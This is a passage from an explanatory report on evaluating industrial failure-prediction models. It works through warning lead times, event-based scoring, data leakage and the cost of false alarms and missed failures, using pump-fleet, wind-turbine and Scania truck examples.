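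Pinciroli Vago and colleagues attribute the decline to the weaker link between the readings and an event further in the future. Suppose the P-F interval is one hour, meaning a fault becomes detectable one hour before the failure, and the prediction window is four hours. About three quarters of the readings labelled "failure ahead" were then taken before the fault was detectable. They look like healthy readings, so the model must either miss them or raise false alarms on a healthy machine. An operator may also change the load or speed after the prediction, which makes the failure harder to predict.

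The scores fell as the prediction window grew, even though longer windows had more examples labelled "failure", so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the decline. With ten minutes of past readings, the wrapping machine's data had 1,183 of these examples for the shortest window and 14,779 for the longest, because a longer window is more likely to contain a failure.

More complex algorithms helped mainly with short prediction windows. Using 20 minutes of readings, an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, scored 0.861 on the 15-minute window, compared with 0.789 for logistic regression. On the four-hour window, logistic regression scored slightly higher, at 0.563 compared with 0.557. On the nitrogen generator, the much simpler random forest had the best average score.

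Using more past readings didn't reliably help either. The average score for the wrapping machine peaked with 20 minutes of readings and fell when more were added. *Machine learning-based failure prediction in industrial maintenance* (Leukel, González and Riekert, 2022) found a similar pattern in two years of data from a maker of precision metal parts. Performance depended critically on the prediction window, and a longer reading window sometimes improved it and sometimes made it worse.

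The scores for the wrapping machine are uncertain because a year of its data contained only 13 alarms of the kind the models had to predict. The researchers also balanced the test data so that "failure" examples were about as common as the rest. Such examples are much rarer in normal running, so precision would be lower.

For a machine with an operator beside it, 15 minutes' warning may be enough, and the researchers consider it suitable for the wrapping machine. A team that needs 18 days' warning needs a measurement that shows the fault at least that early, because extending the prediction horizon of such a model won't provide it.

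### Warnings achieved on wind turbines

The monitoring company Brüel & Kjær Vibro grades developing faults from severity 4 (least severe) to severity 1 (most severe). In *Generator bearing defect development*, Skrimpas, Dragiev and colleagues (2016) used 340 of the company's alarm reports on 119 defects in wind turbine generator bearings to measure how quickly the damage progressed to more severe grades.

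| Change in severity | How quickly it happened |
|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 60% within 4 months, 80% within 10 months |
| 3 to 2 | 60% within 2 months, 80% within 4 months |
| 2 to 1 | 85% within 2 months |

The damage sped up as it got worse, so an owner who waits for a more certain diagnosis loses the slowest and most useful part of the P-F interval. The times also varied widely. At severity 4, most bearings moved up a grade within four months, but one in five took more than ten. These figures are better supported than the training charts, although they measure the time to the next grade, not to functional failure. When an owner replaced a bearing early, the time it would have taken to reach the next grade is unknown.

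Ørsted, a Danish company that runs offshore wind farms, has used sensors that detect metallic debris to look for signs of generator failure. GreentechLead's *Renewable energy news* reports that combining these sensors with a monitoring model raised the share of failures detected early from near zero to 70%, with at least three months' warning. For comparison, replacing a gearbox took almost 50 days in the previous section's offshore model, not counting any wait for weather or parts.

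Ørsted's product page describes a patented sensor that detects when a wedge has come out of the generator, before the generator malfunctions, but gives no detection rate. The 70% is a recall figure, and without the total number of failures, it could mean 7 out of 10 or 70 out of 100. GreentechLead gives no figure for false alarms either. Each false alarm could lead Ørsted to plan a major replacement at sea for a healthy generator.

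The peer-reviewed study *Condition monitoring of wind turbine faults* (Hansen, MacDougall and colleagues, 2024) proposes two simple statistical methods for detecting a sudden change in the debris reading at an offshore generator. One keeps a running average that gives the most weight to recent readings, and the other raises an alert when the change between readings exceeds a fixed limit. Three of the study's five authors work at Ørsted.

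The running average is less affected by a single odd reading, but it adds to the detection delay. If each new reading has a weight of 0.2, the average reflects only 20% of a sudden jump after one reading and 59% after four. With hourly readings, the delay is a few hours, which hardly matters when the warning is three months.

Ørsted's reported improvement came from a new instrument as well as a model. Vibration from a wedge that is working loose appears earlier than debris from one that has come out, so the two methods should have different P-F intervals for the same fault. The patent application estimates at least three months' warning from vibration, the same as the minimum reported for Ørsted's system, but neither figure comes with the failure records needed to tell which method gives more warning.

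## Score a model by the warnings that come in time

Once a plant knows how much warning a repair needs, it can test a model on past data by counting the failures the model would have flagged early enough. Many tests instead count the readings the model labels correctly, which can make a useless model look excellent.

### Why accuracy over single readings misleads

If each of the ten failing bearings in the pump fleet shows detectable wear for nine weeks, a model that never raises an alert gets 90 of the year's 10,400 scores wrong, so its accuracy is 99.1%. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, if a share p of the readings is faulty, a model that never alerts has an accuracy of 1 − p.

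A model that flags 30 of the 90 faulty pump-weeks and raises 104 false alarms would get 164 scores wrong, for an accuracy of 98.4%. That is less accurate than never raising an alarm, but the model could warn the team in time about six of the ten failures, as the worked example below shows.

Researchers often use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead. This is the chance that a random reading from before a failure gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on how rare failures are, but it covers every alert threshold, while a plant uses only one. In the simulated refrigerator test, Benamirouche and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.80 for one refrigerator, where their model, before adaptation, caught two of six failures and raised seven false alerts. On another refrigerator the AUROC was 0.526, close to guessing, but the model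 caught three of six failures with three false alerts.

### How to score whole failures

Scoring by event means counting each failure once, however many readings came before it.

1. List the failures, with the date on which each machine stopped doing its job.
2. Set the latest alert that counts as usable. For the pumps, this is 18 days before the failure.
3. Set the earliest alert that counts. For the pumps, 63 days is reasonable, because that is the P-F interval of the typical bearing fault.
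4. Merge repeated alerts on the same machine into one.
5. Label each failure as having a usable warning, a late warning or no warning. Count every merged alert that matches no failure as a false alarm.

The earliest date matters because a model is more likely to succeed by luck when the window is wide. If 1% of healthy pump-weeks produce a false alarm, a nine-week window has about a 9% chance of containing at least one false alarm. For a one-year window the chance is 41%, so a model with no skill would seem to predict about four failures in ten.

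Without a deadline for warnings, the score includes some that come too late to use. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, the study of failing graphics processors, counts any alert in the 48 hours before a failure, a window chosen by operators. One comparison model caught 88.5% of one type of failure, with a median lead time of 2.75 hours. The study's own system caught only 42%, but with a median lead time of 22 hours. If moving the work elsewhere and inspecting the processor took six hours, at least half of the comparison model's detections would come too late.

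*Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) applies a stricter rule to fusion machines, which need time to respond before the plasma collapses. Its main test sets a deadline 40 milliseconds before the collapse and uses only the information available to the model by then. This deadline is separate from the horizon used to train the model. A maintenance team can likewise train a model to predict failures within 30 days and still require it to pass the 18-day test.

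Merging alerts affects precision most. The pump model flags 30 faulty pump-weeks, but these belong to eight failures. Counted week by week, 30 of its 134 alerts are correct, or 22%. After merging, 8 of 112 are correct, or 7%, if each false alarm lasts a single week. The 7% figure is closer to what the analyst experiences, because five alerts in a row about one bearing lead to one investigation.

The system in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* merges alerts using a cooldown, a set time after each alert when it sends no more about the same fault on the same processor. Removing the cooldown lowered the F1 score for all four types of failure and recall for three of them. Sending repeats can't by itself make a model miss failures, so the tuning probably produced stricter settings once repeats were penalized.

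### A year of alerts in the pump fleet

Here are the results for the pump fleet over one year, after merging.

| Result | Number | Lead times |
|---|---|---|
| Usable warning | 6 | 45, 38, 33, 30, 26 and 21 days |
| Late warning | 2 | 12 and 5 days |
| Missed failure | 2 | None |
| False alarm | About 104 | Not applicable |

The model alerted the team to eight of ten failures, so its recall is 80%. Only six of those alerts came at least 18 days before the failure, which is the time a repair needs, so the usable recall is 60%. The median lead time of 28 days doesn't show this shortfall. The analyst also has to go through about 14 alerts to find each correct one.

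Ten failures are too few to estimate usable recall precisely. If a model gives usable warnings for six of them, a standard 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%, so another model with a usable recall of 70% in the same year might be no better.

Usable recall depends on the response as well as on the model.

| Response | Required lead time | Failures with enough warning |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump in a controlled way | 5 days | 8 of 10 |
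| Planned repair with a spare bearing in stock | 11 days | 7 of 10 |
| Planned repair with a bearing on order | 18 days | 6 of 10 |
| Planned repair when the supplier has run out | 39 days | 1 of 10 |

Keeping a spare bearing would give enough time to act on one warning a year that now comes too late, without any change to the model. If the supplier were late, there would be time for only one of the ten repairs.

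### Lead times averaged only over successes

The median lead time of 28 days leaves out the two failures the model missed. Counting those as zero days lowers the median to 23.5. Leaving out missed failures can also make a worse model look better. If the model had also missed the two failures it caught 12 and 5 days ahead, its median would have risen to 31.5 days.

Something similar may have happened in the refrigerator test. Before adaptation, Benamirouche and colleagues' model detected 36 of 59 failures, with a mean lead time of 132.8 hours. After adaptation, it detected 54, and the mean fell to 101.2 hours. The researchers interpret this as alerts starting closer to the failure, but the 18 additional detections may instead have come with shorter warnings and pulled the average down. If each missed failure counts as zero hours of warning, adaptation raised the mean from about 81 hours to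 93.

Roelofs and colleagues likewise report an average lead time of 3.9 days for heating substations, but that average covers only the 60% of faults that their preferred model detected. The average over all faults is about 2.3 days if missed faults count as zero. A table like the one for the pump fleet is more useful than these averages because a planner can look up how often the model gave the warning time they need.

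### The CARE score for wind turbines

To compare models before choosing one, a plant needs data from machines with known faults. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) provides such data from 36 turbines at three wind farms, along with a scoring method. Each of the 95 datasets has a year of ten-minute readings for training and 4 to 98 days for testing. In 44 of them a fault develops during the test period, and in the other 51 the turbine behaves normally.

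CARE stands for coverage, accuracy, reliability and earliness. The model labels each reading as normal or anomalous, and each part of the score uses these labels differently:

1. **Coverage** compares the labels with the marked fault period in each of the 44 fault sets. It uses the F score from the wind operators' survey, but with β at 0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. It ignores readings from when the turbine's own status already shows a problem.
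2. **Accuracy** is the share of readings labelled normal in each of the 51 normal sets, again leaving out readings with an abnormal status.
3. **Reliability** treats each set as a single event. As in the heating-substation models, a counter goes up with each anomalous reading and down with each normal one, but never below zero. It stands still when the turbine is not operating normally. If it reaches 72, the set counts as an alert. With ten-minute readings, that takes at least 12 hours. The reliability score is the F score over all 95 events, with β again at 0.5.
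4. **Earliness** gives each reading in the fault period a weight. The weight is 1 for the first half of the period and then falls steadily to 0 at the fault. The score is the total weight of the flagged readings divided by the total weight of all of them.

The final score averages each part over its sets and combines them:

CARE = (coverage + earliness + reliability + 2 × accuracy) / 5

Gück and colleagues count accuracy twice because coverage and earliness both come from the fault sets, and they wanted normal behaviour to matter as much. A model with coverage of 0.5, earliness of 0.4, reliability of 0.7 and accuracy of 0.9 scores 0.68.

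The two exceptions are a model that detects no anomalies, which scores 0, and a model with an accuracy below 0.5, whose final score is its accuracy. A model that flags every reading therefore also scores 0. In the first comparison, random labels scored 0.5, and a common anomaly detector called an isolation forest did no better. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs the readings, scored 0.66.

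The description in the text is a better guide for programming the counter than the printed algorithm, which reverses the status check. As printed, the algorithm would change the counter only when the turbine was not operating normally.

The CARE score doesn't show whether a warning comes early enough to act on. If a model flags every reading from the middle of the fault period onwards, its earliness score is one third, whether the period lasts 60 days and leaves 30 days' warning or lasts four days and leaves two. The CARE score also favours precision, while wind operators in the Fraunhofer IWES survey put recall first. An operator can change β or weight each fault by its cost. The data are also useful without the score, and a 2026 study used them to test ways of setting the threshold.

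### When nobody knows when the fault began

Coverage and earliness both need a start date for the fault, which maintenance records often lack. Gück and colleagues had to estimate some of theirs from the readings. For heating substations, Roelofs and colleagues dropped coverage and measured earliness back from the customer's report:

E = (time of report − time of detection) / W, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

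W is the warning time the utility wants, 24 hours in this test. A fault detected ten hours before the report scores 0.42, one detected at least a day before scores 1, and a missed fault scores 0. The preferred model averaged 0.54. It labelled 98% of the readings in normal periods correctly, which is further evidence that this percentage is a poor measure of early warning.

The pump team could set W to 18 days, but it would need test data from further back than that. Most of the substation tests covered only the seven days before the report. The date of a customer's report is also an imperfect substitute for the date of failure. A customer may notice a cold radiator hours after the heating has stopped, and may never notice a fault that only wastes energy.

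Benamirouche and colleagues simulated the refrigerators, so they had exact failure times. They count a failure as detected only if the alert stays on until the failure, and they measure the lead time from the start of that unbroken alert. Roelofs and colleagues measure it from the first time the counter reaches its limit. The two methods give different lead times if an alert switches off and on again. For a pump whose score first passes the threshold 30 days before the failure, the first method would then count only from the last time the alert came on.

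| What the alert does | Lead time from the first alert | Lead time if the alert must stay on |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on until the failure | 30 days | 30 days |
| Switches off, then returns 5 days before the failure and stays on | 30 days | 5 days |
| Switches off a day before the failure and does not return | 30 days | Missed failure |

Requiring the alert to stay on prevents a brief, chance spike from counting as an early success. But a planner who orders a bearing on the first day can't know whether the alert will last, and the bearing will arrive whether or not it does. For the pump fleet, the first alert is the better date to count from, provided that a persistence rule removes brief spikes before anyone receives them. The same rule must apply to the healthy pumps when the team counts false alarms.

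Faults are far more common in both the turbine and substation tests than in normal operation, which makes precision look too high, as Roelofs and colleagues point out. Their preferred model had a precision of 92% on 55 faults and 65 normal periods, which implies about three false alarms in 65 healthy weeks. The 93 substations average about 1.5 incident reports each per year. If the model detected 60% of those faults and raised false alarms at the same rate in every healthy week, it would produce about 84 correct alerts and 217 false ones a year, a precision of about 28%.

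### Scoring estimates of remaining life

A model that estimates remaining useful life can be wrong by months at first and still become accurate in time to plan a repair. *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance* (Saxena, Celaya and colleagues, 2010) describes two measures developed at NASA that account for this.

The prognostic horizon is the time left when the estimate first comes close enough to the truth:

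Prognostic horizon = T − t, where t is the first time at which |estimated life − true life| ≤ α × T

T is the time of failure, counted from the start of the record, and α is the error the user will accept. Alpha-lambda accuracy asks whether the estimate is close enough at one chosen moment:

Moment of the check = P + λ × (T − P)

Pass if (1 − α) × true life ≤ estimated life ≤ (1 + α) × true life

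P is the time of the first prediction, and λ is the fraction of the time from P to the failure that has passed when the check takes place. If λ is 0.5, the check takes place halfway between the two.

Suppose a pump fails on day 100, the model makes its first prediction on day 40, and α is 0.1. The prognostic horizon then allows an error of 10 days throughout, while alpha-lambda accuracy allows 10% of the remaining life, which is 6 days on day 40 and shrinks as the failure approaches.

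| Day | True remaining life | Estimate | Within 10 days? | Within 10% of true remaining life? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 days | 85 days | No | No |
| 55 | 45 days | 58 days | No | No |
| 70 | 30 days | 38 days | Yes | No |
| 85 | 15 days | 19 days | Yes | No |

The estimate first comes within 10 days of the truth on day 70, so the prognostic horizon is 30 days, which is longer than the 18-day repair. But a planner who waits for the estimate to fall to 18 days will still be waiting on day 85, when only 15 days are left. The alpha-lambda check detects this problem at the halfway point, day 70, because the estimate of 38 days is outside the allowed range of 27 to 33.

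The permitted error in the prognostic horizon also grows with the length of the record. For a pump that fails on day 1,000, an α of 0.1 allows an error of 100 days, which is far too loose for this team. Users can choose a smaller α, or allow less error when the model overestimates the remaining life than when it underestimates it. For models that give a probability distribution, Saxena and colleagues require a minimum share of the probability to fall within the error limits.

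An estimate can also enter the permitted range, leave it and come back. Sharp, in *Simple Metrics for Evaluating and Conveying Prognostic Model Performance* (2013), argues for measuring the horizon from the last time the estimate enters the range. Sharp also notes that there is no standard way to combine the horizons of many machines, since the average, the shortest and the longest could all be reasonable. A maintenance team can avoid this problem by calculating the share of machines whose horizon is at least the required lead time, which is 18 days for the pumps.

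### A lead time created by the baseline

An anomaly model needs a period of healthy readings as its baseline, and the choice of period can by itself produce a long lead time. Sánchez Andreu (2026) found this in *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, an August audit of the same researcher's January paper. The January paper reported a median lead time of 190 minutes on 17 bearings run until they failed.

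That test skipped the first 5% of each bearing's life and used the next 15% as the baseline. A plant could not have set the baseline this way, because nobody knows how long a bearing will last until it fails. Fifteen of the 17 warnings came within a minute of the baseline's end, and the other two came within five minutes. If a bearing lasts 240 minutes, the baseline ends at minute 48, and an alert right after that has a lead time of about 192 minutes even if nothing in the bearing has changed. The longer a bearing lasted, the longer its lead time was, without exception.

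Sánchez Andreu then set the baseline by elapsed time and tested the nine bearings for which the neural network's outputs were available. Success required a lasting detection late in the test and no false alarm early on.

| Method | Successes | Median lead time of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6 of 9 | 1.5 minutes |
| Ten standard vibration measures | 9 of 9 | 74 minutes |

The simpler method did better on both measures. With a stricter choice of reference data, the neural network succeeded on only one bearing and raised false alarms on eight. The 74 minutes may not measure warning from the first damage, because the dataset doesn't record when damage began.

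The audit also found a problem with false alarms in a separate set of bearing tests. The thresholds in the original paper were meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but on healthy readings kept out of the baseline, the main method's actual rate ranged from 0.05% to 16.6%. Two models with the same target rate may therefore produce very different numbers of false alarms, so a fair comparison has to use their actual rates.

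### Keep training and test machines apart

A model can also score well because it was trained on data from the same machines used to test it, a problem researchers call data leakage. Small differences in how each bearing was made and fitted give it its own vibration pattern. If readings from one faulty bearing appear in both the training and test data, the model can recognise the bearing instead of the fault.

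Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight split the readings into training and test sets at random, nine split them by operating condition, such as load, and one didn't explain its method. Both kinds of split can put readings from the same bearing in both sets. All 18 papers reported results above 94%, and several reported 100%. When earlier studies changed the split to keep each bearing in only one set, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60%.

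Part of such a drop could also come from having fewer bearings to train on, since some are kept for the test. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model the same and changed only the test data. In one simulation with 48 bearings, no model could exceed 90.3% accuracy using only the signs of a fault. When the test used bearings from the training data, a logistic regression model beat this limit, which it could do only by recognising individual bearings. It also did better than a small decision tree on that test. On new bearings, the tree did better once the training data included at least four bearings, so leakage would have led a buyer to choose the worse model.

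Some studies that train and test on different bearings still report strong results. One reached 98.3% on a dataset from Paderborn University, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce results that high.

The right way to split the data depends on how the plant will use the model. If the pump team wants to know how a model will perform on the same 200 pumps next year, the team should train it on earlier years and test it on later ones. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* does this, using the first 60% of the period for training, the next 20% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. If the model must work on new pumps or replacement bearings, all readings from any one pump or bearing should stay on the same side of the split.

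The team also has to choose the threshold without looking at the test results. Benamirouche and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each refrigerator to catch as many failures as possible with few false alerts. *A Synthetic Multivariate Refrigerator Time-Series Dataset for Predictive Maintenance* (2026), which describes the simulated data, confirms that they tested each adapted model on the refrigerator they had adapted it to. The 54 detections out of 59 are therefore a poor guide to performance on a newly connected machine with no recorded failures. The 36 detections before adaptation are a better guide, but still optimistic, because those thresholds also varied by refrigerator.

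## Put a price on false alarms, missed failures and late warnings

The pump model gives six usable warnings and about 104 false alarms a year. Whether it is worth using depends on how much a usable warning saves and how much a false alarm costs, which precision and recall don't measure. Spiegel, Mueller and colleagues (2018) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* that the model with the highest F1 score may not have the lowest maintenance cost.

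### What each error costs

A false alarm takes at least the time of the people who check it. The cost rises if they have to stop the machine or replace a part that had months of life left. Needless work can also create faults. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Imperfect Predictive Maintenance Models in Discrete Manufacturing* (Gutschi, Furian and Voessner, 2023) notes that maintenance can leave a machine in any condition from as good as new to as bad as broken. Each false alarm also takes attention away from other alerts and, over time, reduces the team's trust.

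A missed failure costs the repair, the lost production and any damage to other parts. The machine also stays down longer, because nobody has diagnosed the fault or fetched the part beforehand. In the factory that Gutschi and colleagues simulated, this preparation typically takes 4.4 hours and the repair itself 4.0, so a breakdown stops a machine for about twice as long as a planned repair.

A late warning costs less than a missed failure if the team can still act on it, for example by stopping the pump before the bearing breaks up.

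Lost production is the hardest of these costs to estimate, because it depends on the machines around the one that stops. Gutschi and colleagues simulated a line of 15 production steps linked by conveyor belts, which hold enough parts to cover short stops. Perfect predictions for 70% of the suitable machine units raised output from 477,533 to 502,551 parts a year, or 5%, and cut maintenance work from 6,360 hours to 3,735. Output jumped when predictions covered 40% of the units and again at 70%, probably because they had reached machines that were holding up the line.

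When the simulation's predictions were imperfect, missed failures did more harm than false alarms to both output and working hours. But a false alarm in this simulation is a repair done too early on a part that is already wearing. The simulation also assumes that staff and spares are always available, and it puts no price on the part's lost life. It therefore provides little evidence about the harm from 104 alerts on healthy pumps.

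### A year of pump alerts in money

Suppose an unplanned bearing failure costs the pump plant 60,000 and a planned repair costs 8,000. Each usable warning then saves 52,000, and six save 312,000.

| Cost of one false alarm | Cost of 104 false alarms | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 104,000 | Gain of 208,000 |
| 3,000 | 312,000 | Break-even |
| 4,000 | 416,000 | Loss of 104,000 |

The lowest figure might cover a visit with a vibration meter, and the highest might include stopping the pump and opening it. The results leave out the inspections for the two late warnings, which would cost another 2,000 to 8,000. They also leave out the sensors, the software and the analyst's salary.

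This calculation assigns no value to the late warnings, although they came 12 and 5 days before failure, early enough for a controlled stop. If a controlled stop cut the cost of a failure from 60,000 to 45,000, the two warnings would add 30,000 to the gain. With a spare bearing in stock, the 12-day warning would be early enough to save the full 52,000. The team can compare that saving with the cost of keeping spares.

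These gains are measured against having no warning. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) uses the same kind of baseline for 2,000 simulated machines, where 66 failures at $25,000 each cost $1.65 million. A plant that already inspects its machines should compare the model with those inspections. If technicians would have found three of the six pump faults anyway, the model saves only 156,000 and breaks even when each false alarm costs 1,500.

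### The precision needed to break even

The same sum gives the lowest precision at which a model pays for itself. Let s be the saving from a usable warning, c the cost of a false alarm, and p the share of alerts that are usable warnings. For N alerts:

Gain = N × p × s − N × (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p is greater than c / (c + s).

For the pumps, the break-even precision is 1.9% if a false alarm costs 1,000, 5.5% if it costs 3,000 and 7.1% if it costs 4,000. The model gave six usable warnings and 104 false alarms, a precision of 5.5%, so it breaks even when a false alarm costs 3,000.

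Ordinary precision also counts the two late warnings as correct, which raises it to 8 in 112, or 7.1%. A team using this figure would think the model broke even at 4,000 per false alarm. It actually loses 104,000, because the team would have wrongly credited 52,000 to each late warning.

A model can pass the break-even test and still save little. A model that raised one correct alert a year would have perfect precision but save only 52,000.

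### The EDP wind turbine challenge

The energy company EDP used prices to score a public contest, under the rules in its *HTW 2018* (2018). Teams had to predict failures in five components, using two years of SCADA data from five turbines. A detection counted only if it came 2 to 60 days before the failure and identified the right turbine and component. EDP charged the cost of an inspection for any other detection and the cost of a full replacement for any failure without a valid detection. An alert one day before a gearbox failure therefore scored worse than no alert, because it incurred both charges.

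*Enabling Co-Innovation for a Successful Digital Transformation in Wind Energy* (Barber, Lima and colleagues, 2022) lists EDP's prices in euros. The last column applies the break-even formula to a warning 30 days ahead.

| Component | Replacement | Repair | Inspection | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 11% |
| Generator | 60,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 18% |
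| Generator bearings | 30,000 | 12,500 | 4,500 | 34% |
| Transformer | 50,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 6% |
| Hydraulic group | 20,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 19% |

EDP assumes that a longer warning saves more:

Saving = (replacement cost − repair cost) × days of warning / 60

Detecting a gearbox fault 60 days ahead saves €80,000, and detecting it two days ahead saves €2,667. This calculation is simpler than the one in the pump example, where the value of a warning jumps once there is time for a planned repair.

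EDP later posted the challenge again on a research platform and received six solutions. Barber and colleagues compared five of them with EDP's own model, using data from the turbine with the most failures. They left out the sixth, which detects sudden changes in the data and is mainly useful for cleaning it. The blind test covered four months and contained one failure, in the hydraulic group.

| Model from | Detected the failure | False alarms | Contest score (€) | Saving compared with no model (€) |
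|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Catarina | Yes | 2 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Texas A&M | Yes | 3 | 4,867 | 4,867 |
| EDP | No | 0 | −20,000 | 0 |
| Colorado | No | 1 | −24,500 | −4,500 |
| Voltalia | No | 2 | −29,500 | −9,500 |
| TU Delft | Yes | 4 | −38,683 | −38,683 |

The Delft model detected the failure but still lost the most, because its alarms didn't identify the component and each one could lead to several inspections.

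The last two columns differ because the contest charges for missed failures. A model that never raised an alert would score −€20,000 in this test, although Barber and colleagues treat zero as the score for having no model. The score also rewards a detection twice, by adding the saving and by not charging for the replacement. Under EDP's prices, switching from EDP's model to the Santa Catarina model would have saved €10,500. Barber and colleagues report a saving of €30,500, which is more than the €20,000 the only failure could have cost.

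In the training period, which had six failures, a model that raised no alarms would have scored −€240,000. The Texas A&M model scored best, at −€56,008, and only the Voltalia model, at −€251,000, scored worse than it would have with no alarms. It had raised alarms for most of the failures, but most of those alarms came so early that they counted as false under the rules. When Barber and colleagues accepted warnings up to 90 days ahead, the Santa Catarina model's training score rose by more than €100,000. A contest with so few failures can't reliably rank the models, especially when the scores depend so much on the rules.

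### Scania's cost matrix

The truck maker Scania also assigns different costs to different degrees of lateness. In *SCANIA Component X dataset*, Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) published records of an unnamed engine component from more than 33,000 trucks. Given a truck's readings up to a random moment, a model has to predict how soon the component will fail. Class 0 means failure is more than 48 time steps away, and classes 1 to 4 mean it is 24–48, 12–24, 6–12 and 0–6 steps away. Scania doesn't reveal how long a step is.

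Company experts set the cost of each error in a matrix of five actual classes by five predicted ones. A correct prediction costs nothing. Otherwise, the cost depends only on how many classes the prediction is off and in which direction:

| Classes off | Prediction too urgent | Prediction not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 200 |
| 2 | 8 | 300 |
| 3 | 9 | 400 |
| 4 | 10 | 500 |

An unnecessary workshop check on a class 0 truck costs 7 to 10. Missing a faulty truck or raising the alert too late costs 200 to 500, as it can mean a breakdown or an expensive change to the customer's transport plans.

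The test set has 4,903 trucks in class 0 and 26, 15, 41 and 60 in classes 1 to 4. Two strategies that need no model give a baseline:

- Never alerting costs 26 × 200 + 15 × 300 + 41 × 400 + 60 × 500 = 56,100.
- Putting every truck in class 4 costs 4,903 × 10 + 26 × 9 + 15 × 8 + 41 × 7 = 49,671.

A model is therefore useful only if its predictions cost less than 49,671. Checking every truck costs less than checking none because labelling a truck in classes 1 to 4 as class 4 saves about 391 on average, while an unnecessary check costs 10. At those costs, checking breaks even when 2.5% of the checked trucks are in classes 1 to 4, and 2.8% of all the trucks are in those classes.

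*Two-Stage LightGBM Framework for Cost-Sensitive Prediction of Impending Failures of Component X* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the lowest published cost, 36,314, which is 27% below the baseline. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) reports 37,733, using only the last reading from each truck, and lists earlier results of 39,123, 47,612 and 49,671. The last of these is exactly the cost of putting every truck in class 4, so that model may have done so.

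These low costs come with many false alarms. The model that Dimidov and colleagues chose flagged 128 of the 142 trucks in classes 1 to 4, but also 3,147 of the 4,903 in class 0. Its precision was 3.9%, and unnecessary checks made up 30,951 of its total cost of 37,733. They acknowledge that so many false alarms turn the policy into a kind of preventive maintenance.

The matrix also gives little incentive to predict the middle classes. Kim and Kim explain that calling a less urgent truck "class 4" costs at most 10, while calling a class 4 truck less urgent costs at least 200. Their model correctly classified 77% of the class 4 trucks but almost none of those in classes 1 to 3. A fleet manager would learn which trucks to check now, but not which could wait for a convenient date. *Cost-Sensitive Deep Learning for Scania Component X* drops the five classes during prediction and classifies each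 truck only as healthy or at risk.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a low cost here either. *Cost-Optimised Machine Learning Model Comparison for Predictive Maintenance* (Yang and Iqbal, 2025) reports 98% accuracy for its best model, which takes a vote among three algorithms. That model cost 8.37 per truck, only 3% less than the 8.62 for never alerting. Only one other model did better than never alerting. The study seems to have used different test data, because never alerting costs 11.12 per truck on the official test set, so its total of 41,600 isn't comparable with the other results.

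### Costs over the life of a part

EDP and Scania charge for an unnecessary inspection but not for replacing a good part too soon. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, include that loss by measuring maintenance cost per unit of time. They apply a replacement rule to the model's predictions for parts that ran until they failed, then work out what the rule would have cost:

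Cost rate = average maintenance cost per part / average time in service

Their metric, M, compares this with the cost rate under perfect prediction, when the team replaces each part at the last opportunity before it fails:

M = (cost rate with the model − cost rate with perfect prediction) / cost rate with perfect prediction

An M of 0 is perfect, and an M of 0.5 means that maintenance costs 50% more than it would with perfect prediction.

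Suppose ten bearings would each last 1,000 days, and the pump plant's prices apply. The team replaces nine on day 900 because of the model's alerts, but the model misses the tenth, which fails. The total cost is 132,000 over 9,100 days of service, or 14.5 a day. Perfect prediction would cost 80,000 over 10,000 days, or 8 a day, so M is 0.81. If the team had replaced all ten on day 900, M would have been 0.11. At these prices, losing a tenth of every bearing's life costs much less than one missed failure.

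Kamariotis and colleagues also include the cost of ordering a new part too early or too late. If the part arrives after the old one has failed or been removed, each day of waiting adds the cost of having the machine out of use. If it arrives early, each day adds a storage cost. A late warning therefore costs more the later it comes, which is closer to a planner's experience than EDP's two-day cut-off.

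M depends on the replacement rule as well as the predictions. In a simulation of 2,000 parts, the same predictions gave different values of M under different rules, so a plant should compare models using the rule it would follow. The estimates were noticeably uncertain even with 2,000 parts, and few plants have nearly that many recorded failures. The metric also leaves out inspections, so it doesn't include the cost of a false alarm that a technician checks and dismisses.

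### What to do when the costs are guesses

One objection is that these prices are largely guesswork. Scania's come from its experts' judgement. Barber and colleagues point out that once a team has repaired a fault, nobody can know how it would have developed, so the saving is always an estimate.

But if the team leaves prices out and judges the model by accuracy, it treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad. For the pump plant, that is a much worse guess than 52,000 for a missed failure and 1,000 for a false alarm. The team also doesn't need exact prices. If it is confident that a false alarm costs less than 3,000, it knows the model pays for itself.

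The simplest check is to recalculate the result with low and high values for each uncertain cost. For the pumps, the yearly result is 6 × (failure cost − 8,000) − 104 × false-alarm cost.

| Cost of an unplanned failure | False alarm costs 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 80,000 | 28,000 | −76,000 | −284,000 |
| 60,000 | 260,000 | 208,000 | 104,000 | −104,000 |
| 90,000 | 440,000 | 388,000 | 284,000 | 76,000 |

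At 1,000 per false alarm, the model pays for itself in every row. At 2,000, whether it does depends on the cost of a failure, so the team should look up what its last few breakdowns cost before deciding.

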